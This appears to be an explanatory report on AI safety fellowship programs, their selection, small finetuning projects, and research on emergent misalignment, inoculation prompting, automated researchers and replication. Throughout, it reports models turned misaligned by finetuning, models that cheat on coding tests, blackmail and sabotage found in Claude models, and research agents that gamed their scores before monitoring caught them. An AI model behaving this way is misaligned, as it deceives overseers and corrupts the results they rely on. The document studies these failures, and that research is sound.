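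Kidd pointed to the falling acceptance rate and to measures of technical ability, such as mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores, all of which had consistently risen. Kidd thought Habryka was noticing a shift among mentors from theory toward experiments. From personal experience, Kidd rejected the claim about half the participants, but was willing to bet that fellows now spent much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than they had three years before. Kidd considered this change good. Few people had engaged with the strategy workshops and reading groups that MATS had offered.

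Habryka did not consider the acceptance rate evidence of quality. He worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. More competition gives applicants more reason to work on whatever the program measures, so Habryka would expect the rate to fall if the problem were getting worse. He suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors simply wanted machine learning skill. Kidd basically agreed, saying that a growing number of mentors cared mainly about carrying out research, and called this "a feature, not a bug".

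Kidd and Habryka ended up largely agreeing that MATS had more mentors who wanted technical execution and that it admitted people who were good at it. They disagreed about what a training program should select for. Kidd was willing to let fellows learn strategy and research judgment on the job. Habryka agreed that people could often learn these later, but was very pessimistic about recruiting people who did not seem to care deeply about existential risk.

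Only some of the claims have data behind them:

- **Acceptance rates:** Kidd gave specific figures, though they measure competition and not quality.
- **Technical ability:** Kidd named several measures but had no charts ready and gave no numbers for them.
- **Understanding of AI risk:** Neither side had a test of what fellows know. Habryka's "half" was an impression, and so was Kidd's denial.
- **The move from theory to experiments:** MATS's published mentor numbers fit this account. In winter 2024-25, the agency track had only six of its 38 mentors. The seven mentors of summer 2022 included people from MIRI and ARC, two organizations known for theory, but there is no count of both rounds by the same categories.

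A commenter who had attended an early round and a recent one said that some recent fellows seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. The commenter guessed that quality had slipped slightly, but remembered more very incompetent people in the early round as well as more impressive ones. Another commenter suggested that if fellows now know less, it is because the first rounds drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and there were only so many of them.

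One critic complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, and the critic confirmed who they were. Kidd said both did important research and that MATS had made a difficult decision using its advisers' views and past fellows' feedback. Mentors can still select for something other than execution. Richard Ngo, for example, chose fellows who would be happy to spend the program thinking.

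Besides technical skill, MATS tells applicants that they should already be familiar with models of AI risk and committed to reducing it. A university group organizer who doesn't work at Kairos says its staff screen strongly for people who care about making AI go well, though how strongly probably varies by program. But a SPAR mentor who needs help with an experiment has less reason to test applicants' views on existential risk than an organization that hopes to shape their careers.

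### What admission tests predict

There is little public evidence that coding tests identify the people who go on to do the best research. Such evidence would make selecting for coding easier to defend. According to an unsigned web report dated May 2026, which analyzes MATS applications but is not on MATS's own website, a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Average ratings in the report stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds.

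Even a solid result of this kind would not show that coding skill is useless, because mentors rate only the people they admit. If nearly everyone admitted can code well, differences in their scores may be too small to matter, although the test could still be keeping out people who would struggle. A commenter on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, a post about a student program, similarly pointed out that a score may make no difference within a pool where everyone is already good enough. In that case, a program might reasonably stop using the score to rank people, but another program with weaker applicants might still need it.

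The preference for experience has exceptions. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account by an applicant who got into an OpenAI safety team's stream for autumn 2026 with no machine learning experience on their resume.

Independence may be the hardest quality to judge in advance. Employers told Teichman that even three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. A SPAR mentor has only one application and perhaps one short interview to go on, so any judgment about independence or originality will be noisy. Mentors can much more easily check whether an applicant can write working code.

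## Why short projects favor small finetuning experiments

Even a mentee who writes working code from the first day has little time to use it. A SPAR mentee works 65 to 260 hours, compared with 400 in ten full-time weeks at MATS. The practical gap is wider, because some tasks take equally long in either program. A one-hour weekly team meeting takes up a fifth of the time of a mentee who works five hours a week, but only a fortieth of a MATS fellow's. The mentee must also use the remaining hours to read earlier papers, get someone else's code to run and prepare a poster.

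Part-time projects are shorter on working hours than on calendar time. A SPAR round lasts 13 weeks however few hours people put in, and experiments can run between work sessions. Someone who works two evenings a week has 26 sessions and can start each one with new results if each experiment finishes in two or three days. If every experiment took two weeks, they would have time for about six.

SPAR does not publish a list of what makes a project small enough, but these hours imply at least four requirements:

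- a first step that the team can take in the opening week, such as rerunning a published experiment, since a month spent looking for a question is a third of the round;
- computing that fits within a small grant;
- results within days;
- an outcome worth reporting whichever way it turns out, because a team whose idea fails in week ten can't start another.

Behavioral evaluations meet these requirements most easily, since a team may only need to send prompts to an existing model. Training a large model from scratch costs far too much. In theory projects, the first step is often unclear, and a failed proof may leave nothing to present. A short round therefore favors several kinds of small experiments, including finetuning, though finetuning is the main method in fewer than a tenth of SPAR's projects.

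Finetuning gives researchers more control over causes than evaluation does. They can train two copies of a model on datasets that differ in one respect, then attribute a difference in behavior to that change. A team that tests a finished commercial model can usually only guess which part of its training produced a behavior.

### How LoRA makes finetuning cheap

A language model stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. In full finetuning, the computer may adjust every number in them. With LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, researchers leave an original matrix W as it is, train two much thinner matrices, B and A, and add their product:

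W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. B then has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the rank, which the researcher chooses. Together, B and A contain 8,192 × r numbers. At rank 1, the computer trains 8,192 numbers, one for every 2,048 in W. At rank 32, it trains 262,144, which is still only 1.6% of the number in W.

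A low rank also restricts what the add-on can do. At rank 1, A reduces the layer's input to a single number, and B adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output in proportion to that number. A researcher can investigate what the add-on has learned by looking at when the number is high.

LoRA mainly saves memory. Training normally requires storing several extra values for each weight being adjusted, and LoRA eliminates most of these values. Every training example still has to pass through the whole model, so finetuning a model with 70 billion weights takes much more computation than finetuning one with 7 billion.

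SPAR's maximum grant of $30,000 would pay for 12,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which is enough to run five of them day and night for the whole round. This assumes $2.50 an hour, the price used in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments. Few finetuning teams could make good use of that much computing in 65 hours of work each. Many presumably had less, because Kairos used to keep SPAR's computing costs low. More money would help teams that want to study larger models, but it would not give mentees more time.

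### How emergent misalignment spread

Research on emergent misalignment shows how quickly researchers can take up a question when they can study it cheaply. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, doing so about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected. Some researchers doubt that such questions measure broad misalignment well, but experts surveyed before publication had not expected the result.

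Soon afterward, the team posted a list of follow-up questions called *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, with a link to its code. Some questions needed little more than a new dataset, such as whether other kinds of bad examples would have the same effect, or what would happen if good examples were mixed in. Others concerned the cause, such as whether the effect would still appear without LoRA, or whether researchers could find a pattern of misalignment inside the model and remove it. The team thought groups would rarely duplicate each other's work because the problems were so open-ended, and it did not plan to track who was doing what.

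For a team with three months, this was close to ideal. Rerunning the published code was an obvious first step, and one training run on GPT-4o cost about $32. But the team also warned that the work was harder than it looked. Two models trained in the same way could differ a lot if they started from different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training. Small changes to the test questions could also affect the results. Ten runs on insecure code and ten on harmless code for comparison would cost about $640, which is still cheap for a research project.

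The replies to the list show both the appeal and the difficulty of small finetuning experiments. One reader, who was new to alignment and short of resources, wanted one that was relatively cheap. Another had borrowed a chip from a friend for a few weeks and planned to lower the LoRA rank to 1, expecting that such a small adapter would have room to learn "do bad things" but not the narrower habit of writing insecure code. A third had tried the experiment on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sampled five answers to each question and found no misalignment. The reply was that five might be too few. If a model gives a misaligned answer 5% of the time, all five answers to a question will be aligned about 77% of the time.

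*Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, describes four people's work during the final project week of an ARENA course. They trained GPT-4o on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code as the original study and got misaligned answers about 6% of the time, compared with 20% in that study, but they used only one random seed and the original team used ten. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, barely changed after training on the insecure code but became much more misaligned after training on 2,752 examples of dangerous medical advice that the group had generated for the project. The group also trained a misaligned model on optimistic writing about AI to try to undo the effect, and reported that misalignment fell back to its original level.

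If each of them worked 40 hours, the project took 160 hours, about as much time as one SPAR mentee has in total at 12 hours a week. The week was long enough for the group to produce a new dataset and several results that others could build on, but they did not repeat the main run with other seeds, so the gap between 6% and 20% is hard to interpret.

Edward Turner and Anna Soligo had more time, as fellows in MATS's full-time program. They and their colleagues set out to make better model organisms of emergent misalignment. The best earlier open model had 32 billion parameters and gave coherent answers only 67% of the time, which made it hard to separate misalignment from nonsense. Using new datasets of harmful advice, they produced models that were coherent 99% of the time, and they found emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A student can finetune a model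 of that size on modest hardware.

They also answered two questions from the public list. Emergent misalignment appeared with full finetuning as well as with LoRA, so LoRA was not the cause. It also appeared when they trained a single rank-1 add-on, as the reader with the borrowed chip had hoped. This fits the reader's explanation but does not establish it, since a low rank could make broad misalignment easier to learn for other reasons.

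In a second paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied a model that they had misaligned with nine rank-1 add-ons. They found a "misalignment direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied its misaligned answers. Removing this pattern also largely eliminated the misaligned behavior in other models, which they had trained on different data and with larger add-ons. This suggests that different kinds of bad training data change a model in a similar way. Six of the nine add-ons contributed to misalignment in general, and two were specific to the subject of the training data. The study depended on the earlier work, because the fellows first needed models that were cleanly misaligned and simple enough to analyze.

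Large companies also studied emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI produced it in models trained to reason at length, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. *We Tried to Break Nemotron's Alignment*, from a later ARENA hackathon, tested a model with an unusual architecture. Companies, courses and fellowships were all working on the topic, so it would probably have grown without any one program. Short programs contributed a steady supply of people looking for a project of about this size.

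### Inoculation prompting

By October 2025, two groups had turned to preventing the problem. Both arrived at inoculation prompting, which means asking for a bad behavior during training so that the model shows it less afterward.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a harmless case by training GPT-4.1 on math answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Normally, a model learns both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model answered in English once the instruction was removed. It still learned to use capitals, though somewhat less reliably. They then tried the same approach on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, adding one sentence that described the assistant as malicious. The broad misalignment nearly vanished, but the models still learned the narrow behavior in the data.

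Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising. A model that has been told to speak Spanish already assigns a high probability to Spanish answers, so training does little to change its general habits. In support of this, an instruction that resembled a successful one but did not mention the bad behavior did not protect the model. The protection was incomplete, since some instructions at test time could still bring out broad misalignment.

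Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues developed the method independently through the Anthropic Fellows Program, together with several MATS scholars, and reported it in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They tested it in four settings. In one, the training data taught a model to cheat on coding tests by writing code that passed without solving the problem. Models trained with an instruction to cheat later cheated less and still learned to code. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training generally worked better, so researchers can compare instructions without finetuning a model on each one.

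That shortcut has limits. Wichers and colleagues found the relationship noisy, and in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a follow-up study, the instructions for emergent misalignment often failed to draw out the bad behavior at all, possibly because the untrained model refused. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and that longer training could weaken the protection. Inoculation also works only against behaviors that someone has anticipated.

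Each of these limits is a possible short project, and several appear in SPAR's *Research Projects* (2026), its list for the spring round. Five of the 137 descriptions mention emergent misalignment or inoculation prompting by name. Maxime Riché and Daniel Tan wanted to find out how serious the drawbacks of inoculation prompting are in likely uses. With Victor Gillioz, they offered another project on predicting when it works. Niels Warncke proposed finetuning only certain parts of a model, partly because inoculation can make a model worse at following instructions. Jonathn Chang and Lionel Levine planned to measure emergent misalignment with a benchmark for comparing models' values. The fifth is Fornasiere and Bronzi's project on how emergent misalignment spreads between models.

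The list also shows that the topic reached SPAR through researchers who had already worked on it. Counting Tan, five of the seven people who wrote Tan's paper were mentors that spring, as were three of the five MATS scholars who worked with Wichers. Like many other mentors on the list, they were continuing their own research, so they could describe the next steps precisely and supervise them without much preparation.

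### From cheap experiments to Claude's training

The strongest argument for such experiments comes from Anthropic. Its researchers found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's own reinforcement learning environments went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, which showed that emergent misalignment could arise without training on deliberately harmful examples. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, standard safety training only partly fixed this, leaving a model that behaved well in conversation but not when programming. Anthropic then tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed.

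The Decoder reports that Anthropic now uses the method as a backstop when training Claude. Two project descriptions on the SPAR list also call it "currently used in production at Anthropic". Their mentors did not work at Anthropic, although Gillioz had studied the method with Anthropic researchers. If the descriptions are right, Anthropic was training models with an idea tested in small finetuning experiments by the time the list opened in December 2025, about ten months after the first paper on emergent misalignment.

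One success does not show how often small experiments produce useful results, and people remember inoculation prompting because it was useful. The people who developed it were also mostly full-time fellows or researchers with jobs in the field, so it is better evidence for cheap experiments than for part-time programs. It is also unclear when the method works. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up Anthropic's finding outside the company's production setting. One reader pointed out that an instruction to cheat was associated with the highest average rate of misalignment in these experiments, apparently the opposite of Anthropic's result. The rates were low on most tests and the uncertainty was large, so the reader was unsure how much weight to give the difference.

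Anthropic also uses finetuning to develop other parts of Claude's training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on the blackmail and sabotage that Anthropic's fellows had helped uncover. They often finetuned models on example conversations before trying reinforcement learning, because this let them test many versions of a dataset quickly. Finetuning suits a SPAR team for much the same reason, but Kutasov and colleagues were working on Claude models and could check their results with Anthropic's full set of safety tests.

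### What small models cannot show

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant behaved well in situations like those in the test used to measure misbehavior. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. But training on examples so similar to the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. A different dataset, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, did as well on the original test with far less data and did better on a broader assessment. A part-time team with one benchmark and three months could easily stop at 3% and report the problem solved.

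The results on emergent misalignment vary too much between models to support simple predictions. Insecure code had a strong effect on GPT-4o and a very small one on Llama 3.1 8B. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* found no effect in brief tests on Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. Someone who separately finetuned that model got one disturbing answer about ruling the world, then asked the same question 1,000 more times without getting another as bad. A team that tested only one of these models could have concluded that the problem was serious or that it barely existed, depending on the model.

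A researcher who creates a model organism by training a model on harmful advice learns what such training can do, but not how often a company's normal training would have a similar effect. Anthropic could investigate this because it had its own training environments. SPAR teams can finetune an open model or pay for access to a commercial one, but they generally can't rerun a frontier model's training.

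Some kinds of misbehavior may not appear in small models. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner warned in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that some failures are new in the most capable models, or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to build a test. Others may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see them reliably. Researchers can't use a 0.5-billion-parameter model to study how a stronger model would misbehave during a long task if the small model can't carry out that task.

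Small models are still useful for finding out how an effect works, testing several explanations with little compute, and discarding methods that fail even in easy cases. The results sometimes carry over to larger models. The methods in the study by Chen and colleagues also worked on other models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones used to develop them, but those larger models had at most 14 billion weights, which is still far smaller than a frontier model.

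### Experiments that AI systems can run themselves

Finetuning suits automation for the same reasons it suits newcomers. Chen and colleagues had teams of five AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see one another's results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

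Scores improved on all ten problems, but by very different amounts. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the best method for flattery closed 26%. For every problem, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on one of the problems and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted ideas for seven problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents cost roughly $130 over that time, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

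The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts and so was partly luck. But that difference also makes automation a threat to small projects, because a part-time team can't make 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a person's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

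The agents also tended to settle on similar methods. For flattery, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. The agents cheated in 2.4% of cases, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. Monitoring caught these attempts and none became a reported result, but someone had to build that monitoring.

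Jaffe and Sherburn tested something closer to research judgment. An AI system or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carried them out, so programming skill made little difference. The eight tasks included finetuning models and making them resist hostile prompts, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, to get equally good results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

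An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. The human cost includes pay of $119 an hour, so an expert spent at most 77 hours on a task, about as long as a SPAR mentee working six hours a week spends on a project. A model can now outperform experienced researchers at choosing experiments for a project of roughly this size, if someone has already chosen the problem and a reliable way to score the answer.

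When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of both models they tested fell by about half, although four tasks were too few to rule out chance. The benchmark also doesn't test the choice of problem. Anthropic has tried to measure something like that choice with TASTE, a separate test in which models are given 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. *TASTE* reports that models did worse than human researchers, though one reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their judgments.

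In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, none of the models' 540 final submissions contained a major component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods. This may reflect the budget as much as the participants. Combining methods that already work is a sensible way to improve a score with 40 hours of computing, and a SPAR team in the same position would probably do the same.

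For projects of this size, improving a known benchmark by finetuning a small model is becoming a poor use of a newcomer's time, except as practice. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. A SPAR team could spend its round working out how to detect a problem that has no benchmark yet. This work is harder to plan, and a mentor may find it harder to tell after a month whether the team is making progress.

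Agents could also let a part-time team attempt more. If a mentee can hand an experiment to an agent before going to work and read the results that evening, 65 hours might be enough for a project that used to need a full-time fellow. Agents don't save the mentor as much time, because somebody still has to decide whether a result is real, and models are weak at this. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

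## What participants publish and how it is checked

Neither SPAR nor MATS lists a paper among its requirements. SPAR's reports and MATS's research plan and final presentation can all describe unfinished work. Many participants still hope to produce a paper, because employers who have never met them can find and read it.

SPAR also offered prizes for presentation at its May 2025 Demo Day, with $2,000 each for the best poster and the best short talk and smaller prizes for runners-up (SPAR, 2025). A career fair opened two hours after the poster session began, so mentees could present a poster and talk to MATS, a full-time program, on the same day. METR and the interpretability company Goodfire were also at the fair.

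### How many participants publish

Of these programs, only the Anthropic Fellows Program reports a publication rate with a clear denominator. Anthropic says that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows, or at least 130 people, have published work from their fellowship. The fellowship is full-time and explicitly aims for a public output such as a paper, so a part-time program would probably have a lower rate.

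"Published" has a broad meaning here. Anthropic's examples include benchmarks and an open-source interpretability tool, and some work, such as the study of automated researchers by Chen and colleagues, appears on the company's own blog. The rate also counts people rather than papers. In SPAR's spring 2025 round, one project had 24 mentees and several had only one, so a single paper could have added one published mentee or 24.

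SPAR gives no rate. It offered 46 projects at the start of the round and its Demo Day page lists 43, so nearly all seem to have lasted until the end. SPAR says projects from that round had already won hackathons and got into "leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML", but not how many. NeurIPS usually announces its decisions in September, so a project that began that spring could hardly have been through its review by May. The sentence may refer to work that started earlier, or SPAR may have added it later.

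MATS has surveyed its alumni about their publications, but those figures can include work from after the program.

### Why fellows prefer legible projects

Richard Ngo, a researcher who mentors at MATS, argues that legible projects help fellows' careers most, even when a mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. At a recent round's poster session, Ngo found a large majority of the projects "shallow" and saw few that even seemed to be heading toward deep scientific work. Ngo named one fellow as an exception but said this fellow's core assumptions were wrong.

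Ngo looked at the posters only briefly and held them to a demanding standard, and he granted that deep work is hard to complete in three months. The point about careers doesn't depend on the posters, though. In 2017, Ngo spent a three-month internship with the researcher Owain Evans mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. It produced some blog posts and nothing very legible, but Ngo believes it encouraged him to think more deeply afterward.

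For a later MATS round, Ngo therefore picked fellows who seemed happy to think for the whole program without feeling they had to produce anything. Ngo didn't yet know how this would turn out, and there seems to be no public account of what those fellows did. One applicant with no technical background replied that such mentors were incredibly hard to find, and that most mentors seemed to want someone to test a very specific hypothesis.

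Picking such people helps one mentor but doesn't change what employers reward. A good reference might help more. Teichman found that some employers trust a colleague's reference more than publications, so someone who spent three months thinking well could still get a job on a mentor's recommendation. That is less likely at SPAR, where the mentor may be a graduate student employers have never heard of.

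### The dispute over Anthropic's fellows

The wish to publish can also lead a program to produce papers outside its subject. In August 2025, an Anthropic researcher praised the fellows' output and encouraged people to apply. A commenter objected that two of the roughly six papers from the latest round were not about AI safety at all.

One of the two papers shows that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. It includes a test related to self-preservation, but the commenter said most of it has nothing to do with safety. The other presents a way to train models on tasks without labeled answers, and its abstract mentions improving the training of frontier models. The commenter considered this capabilities research with weak evidence of any safety benefit. For example, the paper measured truthfulness with a test of common misconceptions, which mostly shows whether a model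 knows the right answer.

Another researcher did not mind if about a sixth of the projects ended up outside safety and another sixth served both safety and capabilities, since research often turns into something other than what people planned. The researcher asked whether fellows who had spent months on a project and found something interesting should "just not publish, having nothing to show for their fellowship". Any safety findings in the paper would also go unpublished. The commenter answered that applicants should at least know about this in advance, because otherwise they might unexpectedly have to decide whether to refuse a project.

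The discussion then turned to whether this was "safetywashing" (presenting other work as safety research) and whether safetywashing requires intent. One participant thought any safety research from a leading AI company deserved suspicion because of the money involved. Another knew many of the people behind the papers, was confident that they cared about safety, and guessed that both papers did more good than harm.

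A fellow can reasonably publish a paper to have something to show, but that doesn't make it safety research. Anthropic's 65% presumably includes fellows whose projects drifted away from safety. A SPAR team whose project drifts must also decide in its last few weeks whether to publish, with even less time to start again.

### AI Safety Camp and selective venues

Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of AI Safety Camp, wrote that its organizers do not focus on getting participants into highly selective journals or conferences. They want people on the edge of the field to learn by doing and find out whether the work suits them. Ellen wrote that the camp's papers "came out anyway", and argued that most of the safety research people now value did not first appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

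When the camp was short of money, a critic suspected that funders had good reason to turn it down and went through the papers on its fundraising page. Only two were from after 2021, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a NeurIPS workshop. The critic thought this was a poor rate for a camp whose latest round had 52 participants.

The numbers are too small to show a decline. A former participant pointed out that the page listed only eight papers, going back to the first camp in 2018. Ellen said that a drop in the relative number of papers would have worried the organizers, and referred to a list of about 50 research outputs that also included forum posts. One reader at first found the criticism helpful, but later decided that a lack of papers was unsurprising in a program for people at such an early stage.

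The critic also looked at one of the camp's forum posts on soft optimization, which means making an AI pursue a goal less than all-out. The critic judged it slightly weaker than a post of their own that had taken nine person-weeks, and estimated that the camp's team had spent 24 person-weeks. A team member thought 12 to 15 was more accurate, since the members were beginners who worked around ten hours a week and spent much of that time learning.

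But the critic also cared about conferences because peer review is a basic check that work is new, clearly written and above some minimum standard. The camp doesn't aim for selective venues, which saves its participants the work of preparing a submission but means it has to rely on someone other than peer reviewers to notice mistakes.

### What review a result gets

Research on emergent misalignment has appeared in a range of venues that program participants might use, from a forum to a journal. The original paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, came out as a preprint in February 2025 and was presented at ICML and at a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The journal *Nature* then published a version by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Turner, Soligo and colleagues first shared their follow-up work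 in a forum post, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. ICLR accepted their later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, for 2026.

| Venue | Usual checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | None before posting, then comments from any readers who take an interest | *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* |
| Preprint | A brief screening that does not test whether the results are right | First version of *Emergent Misalignment* |
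| Workshop | A light review, often of unfinished work | Workshop version of *Emergent Misalignment* |
| Conference | Several assigned reviewers, whom the authors can answer | *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* |
| Journal | An editor and reviewers, often over several rounds | Betley and colleagues |

*The checks are typical ones, and individual venues differ.*

A team that finishes in May can publish a forum post or preprint the same week, but a conference decision takes months. The mentees may have moved on to other programs or jobs by the time someone has to answer the reviewers.

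Peer review is also better at catching unclear concepts than faulty measurements. One of *Nature*'s reviewers found it very unclear how emergent misalignment differed from two older ideas: data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in the training data, and goal misgeneralization, in which a model pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The reviewer also wanted more discussion of the hypotheses behind the experiments. These criticisms are useful, but reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so they can easily miss a fault in how a team measured its results.

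### Problems with measuring emergent misalignment

Most studies of emergent misalignment use a similar test. The finetuned model answers open-ended questions, and a second model, the judge, scores the answers. Reusing the questions and judge from earlier work can save time in a short project, but it also carries over their faults.

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a class project at Georgia Tech in which students finetuned a model with 4 billion weights on ordinary datasets, such as customer support conversations and short stories. The standard test indicated emergent misalignment. When the students read the answers, they found that the model trained on fiction had replied to a serious question about scuba diving with rambling comic prose. Models trained to write database queries or structured data had answered in those formats. The customer support model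 had told someone it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which looked more like ignorance than malice.

The students told the judge what each model had been trained on and asked it to count only answers that showed a generally misaligned character. The rates fell, leaving only trace amounts of emergent misalignment on certain types of question for the finance and fiction datasets.

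Jan Betley, who worked on the original paper, replied that the team had revised its judge many times and checked by hand that it worked for GPT-4o. The judge had a separate label for answers that were just stray code. Betley thought a less careful judge was a minor problem for someone who only wants to know whether the effect exists, because that person can read the answers. It is a serious problem for anyone claiming that one model is more misaligned than another. Follow-up projects often make such claims, since trying a new model or dataset is an obvious way to extend a published experiment.

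*Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a post on a personal blog, reports a failed attempt to repeat the original experiment. Its author finetuned an open model that the original team had also tested, using the original settings and a memory-saving version of LoRA. According to the author, the model collapsed into writing code and did not show emergent misalignment.

Readers have found problems in other follow-up work:

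- **A missing control:** A reader pointed out that Tennant and colleagues had tried to realign their model only with optimistic writing about AI, and not with unrelated text. Any further training might have made the model forget its bad habits.
- **Length of answers:** *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.
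- **Choice of questions:** One reader of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* noted that GPT-4o's original rate of 20% fell to 5.7% on questions the team had fixed in advance, hardly different from the 5.2% of a model trained only to comply with harmful requests.

The same reader doubted that the model organisms in the follow-up were broadly misaligned, because the researchers had trained them on bad advice and then mostly asked them for advice. One of the researchers answered that it was quite a leap from a wrong vitamin recommendation to suggesting that a user murder their husband. They agreed that this was partly a matter of definition. The researcher added that OpenAI's work might be more convincing, since a model that learned to cheat on tasks had also become more deceptive.

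OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment by training models to give incorrect answers in any one of many narrow subjects. Training on correct answers in the same way did not produce the effect, so finetuning alone does not cause it.

The size of the effect is much less certain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that separately measures general ability and each of eight behaviors, and compares each model with its original version and with a version trained on harmless data. The usual single rate was a reasonable guide to overall misalignment, but two models with similar rates could misbehave in very different ways, and a model with a low rate could still have changed greatly in one behavior. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) see similar weaknesses in research on deception and flattery, including vague concepts and fragile datasets, and warn against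 basing decisions about deployment or regulation on such studies.

Unreliable results also hurt newcomers who do careful work. In a discussion of another small finetuning experiment, one reader estimated a 60% to 95% chance that a sensational result from a little-known researcher is a mistake, depending on how surprising it is. This reader had more or less stopped changing their mind in response to such papers until someone did significant follow-up work.

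### Paying people to replicate papers

Zephaniah Roe, whose name appears among SPAR's spring 2025 mentees, replicated the model organisms paper. Roe was concerned that some of its models misbehaved on only a narrow range of questions, and that readers could take the paper's single overall rate as a sign of broad misalignment.

In *zroe1's Shortform*, Roe also reported that several other well-received safety papers were difficult to replicate, and that one popular forum post was "mostly false" and got its good-looking numbers from a very specific evaluation setup. Roe declined to name the post, so nobody else could check the claim. A more senior researcher agreed that many safety papers aren't that replicable, but said that many "only sort of replicate", and that whether this is a problem depends on what the paper claimed.

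Roe estimates that a junior person could test how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year. One reader said they would probably give at least $100,000 to an organization that did this.

The idea led to a replication team, which described its plans in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*. The team would rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, without starting from the original code, then look for weak baselines, effects limited to one model, and limitations the paper left out. It expected most papers to hold up with at most a couple of very minor issues. It accepted that a failed replication could be the replicator's own mistake, and planned to ask the original researchers for comments.

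A skeptical reader asked for a case in which an early replication would have saved other people time. The reply cited an older Redwood Research paper on adversarial training, whose authors had admitted that parts of their first write-up were misleading. This example shows that a paper can be misleading, but not how much work anyone wasted because of it. Another reader thought AI companies probably test any method they intend to use. The reply was that the companies don't publish the results.

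In summer 2026, Second Look Research ran a fellowship for such replications. Many of its most interesting results came from repeating old experiments on newer models. It found, for example, that Google's results on how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5. The fellows often had to work with incomplete code or settings that differed from the paper, and writing up a result could take longer than the engineering.

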